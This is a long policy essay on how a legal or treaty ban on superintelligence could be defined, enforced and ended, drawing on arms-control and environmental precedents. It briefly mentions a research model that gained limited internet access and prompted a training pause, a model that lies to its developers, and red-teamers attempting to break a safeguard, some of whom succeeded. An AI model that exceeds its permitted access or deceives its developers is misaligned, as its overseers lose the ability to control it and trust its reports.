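Both bills forbid something that nobody has built, so a court would have to decide whether a particular project was heading towards it. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a law defined by human extinction would be useless, because a prosecutor could prove the offence only after everyone was dead. Nuclear agreements use quantities that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. It proposes similarly precise limits on abilities such as self-replication, gaining resources and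 systematic deception, with liability even for developers who meant no harm.

Precise limits would help, but inspectors can't measure deception the way they can weigh plutonium. A poker program that bluffs is deceiving people, so a law would have to distinguish it from a model that lies to its developers about what it is doing. Test results may depend on how the testers word their questions, and a model that passes in March may fail in June after someone finds a better way to use it. The standard in the British draft is whether an expert would see a "meaningful increase" in a dangerous skill, and companies can afford to hire experts who would say no.

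Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it, so inspectors could often prove a violation only once the forbidden model existed. The American sponsors must have expected this to some extent, because their summary requires the new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though destroying one might not be possible by then.

A compute limit avoids this problem, because a company can estimate the size of a training run in advance and an auditor can stop it halfway. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the bill's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² within five years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Sixteen H100 chips could do that much computation in about a month, so the department would have to regulate university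 laboratories.

Legislatures are slow to change compute limits. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it. If that took two years, the old limit would be nine times too loose by then.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested another measure on 30 November, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that a model gave to the word that actually came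 next, its perplexity is

e^(average of −ln p).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit would not allow better models as training became more efficient.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A model can get much better at writing software this way without getting better at predicting text.

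| What the law measures | Example | When officials can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to the state | ControlAI's draft | Mostly after training | Experts will disagree |
| Particular abilities | The American precursor clause | Mostly after training | Today's models may already be illegal |
| Training compute | The American pause | Before and during training | Better methods loosen the limit |
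| Prediction of text | Altman and Brockman's proposal | During and after training | Models can improve in other ways |

A workable law would probably require permission for AI projects that use more than a set amount of compute, and grant it based on tests of what the AI can do. The regulator would need the power to change the compute limit and the tests without a new vote each time. But that power would also let it loosen the rules whenever a government wanted it to.

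### What companies would gain by breaking the law

Whether companies obey depends partly on the penalty. On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest public offering on record and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Imagine a company of that value with a yearly turnover of $50 billion. Suppose that a forbidden model would raise its value by a tenth, or $175 billion, and that a company caught building one loses this gain and pays a fine of 10% of turnover, or $5 billion. Ignoring the other penalties, breaking the law pays if

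(1 − c) × 175 > c × 5,

where c is the chance of getting caught. The company would profit unless c was above 97%. If it faced the corporate death penalty and stood to lose its entire value instead, a 9% chance would be enough to deter it.

The turnover and gain are invented, but they show why large fines alone would do little. Prison terms matter more, because executives cannot pass them on to shareholders. For the same reason, companies have more to gain from changing the law than from breaking it. If a ban threatened half of a $1.75 trillion valuation, shareholders would have $875 billion at stake. After a public offering, these shareholders may include ordinary savers and pension funds, and politicians would find it hard to ignore their losses.

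Companies moving abroad would threaten a ban less in the United States than in Britain. An American company could move its researchers, but it would also need tens of thousands of chips, and most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. The US government could block the export of those chips, and the Sanders-Casar bill would make it American policy to use export controls against superintelligence projects in other countries.

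### Why companies might want rules

The leaders of these companies also fear accidents, but they don't slow down alone because they fear each other. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. In September they made similar calls for a slower pace. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on the day Sanders unveiled his bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act.

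A national law would meet half of this condition, because it would bind every company in the country at once. It could also protect companies from the antitrust lawsuits that an agreement among competitors to hold back their products might provoke. But Casar said that some in the technology industry opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A company could sincerely hold that position, since Chinese developers would carry on. The position is also convenient, because it lets the company support a halt in principle while opposing any law its own government could pass to require one.

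Licensing might suit the largest companies, because they can afford the lawyers and tests that a federal charter would require and start-ups often can't. These companies' support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a ban, which would stop their own best models as well as their competitors'.

Several current employees of leading AI companies want to go further and have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software for Google DeepMind, said that in his personal view, the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. A handful of employees can't force a company to stop, but they could make violations harder to hide. The British draft would let them report violations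 anonymously, and would give them immunity if they had acted in good faith and tried to prevent the violation.

### Pauses that a company chose

OpenAI has shown that a frontier company will sometimes halt work voluntarily. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August 2026. On 20 September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October and now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in alignment tests.

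These decisions delayed OpenAI, but apparently it did not lose its position. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the new model roughly tied Anthropic's best public one. So a company can stop for a couple of weeks to fix a particular fault without falling behind. But this is weak evidence about a ten-year halt, during which a company would have to give up the income from every later model and keep paying for hardware that it could not use for training.

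Altman and Brockman have said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They may mean it, but their successors and shareholders haven't promised the same. Casar objects to leaving the decision to companies, arguing that no other industry sets its safety rules by its own tolerance for risk.

### Rules that governments have already dropped

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. His administration also dropped Biden's worldwide licensing rule for chips before it took effect.

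The European Union has also pushed back parts of its AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The first obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, so the delay is weaker evidence about frontier AI than the American reversal.

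An act of Congress is harder to undo than an executive order, because repeal requires both chambers and usually the president's signature. But a president can decline to enforce a law. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. A few days later, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that order for about a year while his government arranged a sale. A president could treat a ban on superintelligence the same way, and developers would need only a few months without enforcement to train a stronger model.

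Britain's Parliament can repeal any law by a simple majority. China's leaders face no competitive elections, but they could abandon a ban without a public debate, and foreigners might learn of it late.

For a halt to have a 50% chance of lasting 20 years, the chance that the American ban fails must stay below about 13% in each four-year presidential term, or below about 3.4% for the halt to have the same chance of lasting 80 years, even if nothing else goes wrong. Trump is unlikely to seek such a ban. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

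Regulating AI has some support in both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and other possible candidates for president in 2028 have published their own plans for AI. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attended the same conference on AI as Sanders. A ban that both parties had voted for would be more likely to survive an election than one supported only by progressives.

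### What voters support

Polls have found for years that most Americans favour caution on AI, although the size of the majority depends on the question. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it. The polling company YouGov had found about 60% support, and Rethink Priorities thought its own more neutral wording might explain the difference.

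In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The rules were chosen by 80% and speed by 9%. But keeping rules is a much smaller step than halting development, and the question did not mention China, jobs or the services that people might lose.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2025. It found that 64% thought people should never develop superhuman AI, or should not develop it until it is proven safe and controllable. This figure combines supporters of permanent prevention with supporters of a conditional halt, many of whom would presumably stop supporting a ban once they believed scientists who said the technology was safe.

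Opposition to AI also has causes that a ban on superintelligence would not address. Fortune cites a recent poll showing that Americans had become more worried about AI's effects on the environment. Voters who object to a data centre's electricity use might stop objecting if the owner built a clean power station, and voters worried about unemployment might welcome better AI if the government shared out the profits.

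The TikTok ban suggests that voters can like a ban in principle but object once they notice it would take away something they use every day. About 170 million Americans used the app. According to the Pew Research Center, support for the ban among American adults fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, a few months after the law passed. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because few people thought TikTok threatened their lives.

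A ban on superintelligence would be easier to defend politically if it left existing AI alone, since people rarely miss a product they have never had. Safety is a reason to set the limit lower, because today's models already help with AI research and a limit above them leaves less room for error. The longer companies keep releasing stronger models before a ban begins, the more voters would lose under a cautious limit.

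## How long past bans on technologies have lasted

Some international bans have lasted half a century despite changes of government. But a treaty can stay in force long after someone has broken it, so its age doesn't prove that it worked.

| Ban | In force | Who broke it or left | How others found out | Value of what it banned | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships | 1923–1936 | Italy and Japan built oversized cruisers, and Japan left | Partly by chance | High | Cruisers, submarines and aircraft |
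| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles | 1972–2002 | The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar, and the United States left | Satellites | Doubtful, because the defences worked poorly | The threat of retaliation |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Since 1970 | North Korea cheated and left | Chemical samples | Very high | Protection by a nuclear-armed ally |
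| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union | Defectors | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons |
| Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Since 1989 | Factories in eastern China | Air samples | Moderate | Other chemicals |
| National bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing | Since about 1990 | A Chinese scientist | A journalist, then the scientist himself | Low so far | Fertility treatment and embryo screening |

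### How long cheating went unnoticed

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). The IAEA later reported that inspectors began work that May and sampled the plutonium North Korea had declared. Plutonium changes at a known rate as it ages, so the samples showed roughly when North Korea had separated it from used fuel. They suggested that North Korea had done so several times, not once as it had declared.

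The inspectors then asked to see two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal took effect. When a later deal broke down in 2002, North Korean officials turned the inspectors' cameras to the wall and told the inspectors to leave, the IAEA reported. In January 2003 North Korea claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had already given the rest in 1993.

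The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when the director of one of the laboratories defected to Britain.

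In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union had been building it for several years and did not admit the violation until 1989. The most recent case involves CFC-11, a gas that the Montreal Protocol had banned worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. Emissions fell again within a few years.

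These discoveries came between about one and 14 years after the cheating began. In Gan's example, the time to respond to an AI breakout is 12 months at the start of a pause and then shrinks, so most of these discoveries would have come too late. Large data centres are easier to spot than bioweapons laboratories, which look much like vaccine factories. But the Soviet Union kept a bioweapons programme with tens of thousands of employees mostly hidden for over a decade, and a secret AI project would need far fewer people.

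### Bans that can survive a failure

According to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, the IAEA's board has found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in breach of their inspection agreements. The NPT survived all six cases because one more nuclear-armed state makes the world more dangerous without making the treaty pointless for everyone else. The ozone layer can likewise recover from a few years of illegal emissions.

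If one failure is enough to end a ban, as it would be with superintelligence, the NPT lasted four years, until India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea also built their first weapons after the treaty took effect. (Israel probably had some already.) That is four new nuclear states in 56 years, or one every 14 years on average. If a ban on superintelligence failed at random at the same rate, its chance of lasting t years would be

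e^(−t/14),

which is 24% for 20 years and 0.3% for 80.

Of the four countries, only North Korea had joined the NPT before it built its first weapon, and nobody attacked the other three to stop them, so a ban with wider membership and stricter enforcement might do better. The record has also improved. No new country has tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea did in 2006, and a halt on AI could last indefinitely only if the risk of a breach kept falling like this. Iran could still become the next country to test one. In November 2026 the head of its parliament's national security committee said that parliament would quickly pass a law to leave the NPT once the country's leaders decided to, according to *Fars* (2026), a Russian-language report in Parlamentskaya Gazeta.

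### What people gave up

The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful of these bans, and it required the smallest sacrifice. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered. People could still buy refrigerators and spray cans, made with other chemicals, and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, supported limits once it expected to sell the replacements. Rich countries paid many of the poorer countries' costs. Members stopped trading in the banned chemicals with countries that had not joined.

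The protocol has also adapted well to new evidence. Its members can tighten the limit on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China a veto.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships, which governments wanted much more. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan 315,000. All three saved a great deal of money, but they kept competing in the types of ship that the treaty restricted less. Some ships exceeded even the looser limits. British officials discovered that an Italian cruiser was too heavy when it stopped at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

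Japan's leaders came to resent a naval allowance that was 60% of America's or Britain's. They demanded equality in 1934, failed to get it, and in December gave notice that Japan would leave the treaty. China might react the same way to an AI agreement that preserved the American lead.

The bans on human cloning and gene editing have faced little pressure so far. Dozens of countries prohibit them by national law, but no worldwide treaty bans either, and the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding. No one has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child, but the bans may not be the reason, since cloning often goes wrong in animals and couples who want a baby have safer options.

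In 2018, just after a journalist found his trial in a public register, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child, so the experiment carried a large risk for very little benefit. A safe edit that made children healthier or more intelligent would be a much harder test of the bans on such editing. In the United States, the main obstacle to such an edit is a clause in the federal budget that Congress has to renew every year.

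All of these bans, except those on cloning and gene editing, limited technologies that already existed, at least in some form. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT limits an existing threat, whereas their treaty would prevent one from emerging. They cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a new technology. Governments adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. Armies gave up little because they could still use lasers to aim other weapons, but a government that gave up superintelligence would expect to lose far more.

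### Forgotten technologies and forgotten bans

Famous treaties are a biased sample of the cases in which people held back a technology. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has listed about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology, though many need further study. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that exist better than the ones nobody built. Nobody built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

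It is often hard to tell whether people held back from a technology out of caution. Nuclear-powered aircraft, another of Maas's examples, needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles made them unnecessary. Maas also cites electric cars, which lost ground after 1900 partly because buyers considered petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. If people dropped a technology because it was useless, that doesn't show they could give up a useful one.

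Failed bans are also easy to forget. The five governments that signed the Washington Naval Treaty signed another treaty the same day, against poison gas and unrestricted submarine warfare. It never took effect because France never ratified it, and few people have heard of it. Counting such treaties makes binding agreements look less reliable, even though restraint looks more common once the forgotten technologies are included. No one has counted either group well enough to calculate a success rate.

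Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology would take a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing during development. AI companies already earn billions from models that fall well short of superintelligence.

### What "indefinitely" means in a treaty

The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members could extend it. In 1995 they decided that it "shall continue in force indefinitely" (United Nations, 1995). But any member can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Laurence Helfer notes in *Terminating Treaties* that arms control treaties generally let the departing state judge for itself whether such events have occurred. The United States used a similar clause to leave the ABM Treaty, which also had unlimited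 duration. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (official UK text, FCDO 1980) sets the default rules for treaties without an exit clause. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a member can leave, as the treaty provides or at any time if all members agree. Under Article 56, a member may not leave a treaty that provides no way out unless the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A member leaving on those grounds must give at least 12 months' notice. Helfer describes Article 56 as a compromise between lawyers who disagreed about what a treaty's silence about leaving should mean. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed that disarmament treaties without an exit clause should continue indefinitely.

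Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential reason for signing, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. States can invoke the article only in exceptional cases, according to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*. A state would probably find it hard to leave an AI treaty this way, because negotiators have already foreseen the most likely changes, such as better algorithms or a secret project in a country that hasn't signed.

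Articles 60 and 52 might matter more. Article 60 lets a member suspend its own obligations if another member's serious violation radically changes everyone's position, as a breakout would. If one member cheated, all the others could therefore lawfully stop complying. Article 52 voids a treaty obtained by an illegal threat of force. A government that signed an AI ban to avoid an airstrike could later argue that the ban had never bound it. Article 52 does not mention trade pressure.

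States rarely leave treaties. Helfer reports 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, and only 3.5% of the agreements lost any members this way. But most agreements require much less of their members than an AI ban would.

A treaty can also weaken without losing members. The NPT has 191 members, but in May 2026 its review conference, held every five years, ended without agreement for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference's president called this "disastrous for this regime", Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports.

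### How to end a ban that has done its job

Most proposals for a halt would end it once people could build superintelligence safely. Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including all those in the table above. None of these treaties includes conditions for ending it once its aim has been met. Their exit rules mainly cover states that want to leave before then.

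Finke therefore compares relaxation conditions, which could be written into an agreement to loosen its limits once they are met. A good condition should track the real danger (accuracy), and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met (verifiability). It should also leave governments some freedom to use their own judgement (sovereignty) and, ideally, have worked before (precedent). Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion and precedent the least important.

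| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
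| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is simple, but companies that expected the ban to lapse could spend its last years preparing to race. If the ban instead ended after a period without incidents, anyone who wanted to keep it could cause one. A decade without incidents under strict limits would also be little evidence of what would happen without those limits.

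Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for loosening limits, but it is hard to define. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the risk of extinction, though they might not accept the answer. They could instead require a particular result, such as a model that testers cannot trick into giving dangerous help. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a safeguard and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Under an agreement that relied on the first result, governments would have loosened the limits too early.

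Because nobody can write a good condition yet, Finke recommends an agreement that limits training compute for five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, which the member states would have to accept. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the limits for two more years or end the agreement. The proposal is based on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments mainly to research and left the limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. An AI agreement would impose limits from the start because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thins.

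This plan asks governments for a smaller commitment than the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, so they may be more likely to sign it. But a state that wants to resume development can easily do so by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the limits stay in place if governments disagree.

Finke would also let a member leave after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the legal limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could start work again before the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that other researchers had studied. If no outsider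 had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

A short notice period helps members respond to an outsider but gives them less protection from one another. If China left in order to race, the United States would have four months to prepare, compared with a year under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The Washington Naval Treaty avoided this problem for a time by barring withdrawal before the end of 1936. Its members stayed until then, but Japan gave its two years' notice within days of the deadline for leaving on the earliest possible date.

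### What an AI ban would have in common with the ones that lasted

An AI ban could share several strengths of the Montreal Protocol and the NPT. A few companies make the most important AI equipment, just as a few companies made CFCs, and members could refuse to sell it to outsiders. An AI ban could let members keep existing AI, as the NPT lets its members use nuclear power. An uncontrollable superintelligence, like the loss of the ozone layer, would harm even the country that caused it.

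Oscar Pearce argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that comparisons with weapons treaties have a weakness, because private companies develop most AI. He suggests learning from the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes individuals. The United States and China have not joined the court, so it is a discouraging model for a ban that depends on them. The Montreal Protocol may be a better model because it controlled private manufacturers through national laws.

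AI differs from these earlier cases most in the technology itself. A nuclear bomb needs about as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year. CFCs had good replacements, but a government that wants to dominate its rivals has no obvious replacement for superintelligence. Specialised AI could provide many of its medical and economic benefits, though this might satisfy voters more than military leaders.

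The Washington Naval Treaty, which lasted 13 years, is probably the closest precedent for a ban on advanced AI. A few rivals accepted unequal limits on warships, which they all valued and could measure, while engineers kept finding ways around those limits.
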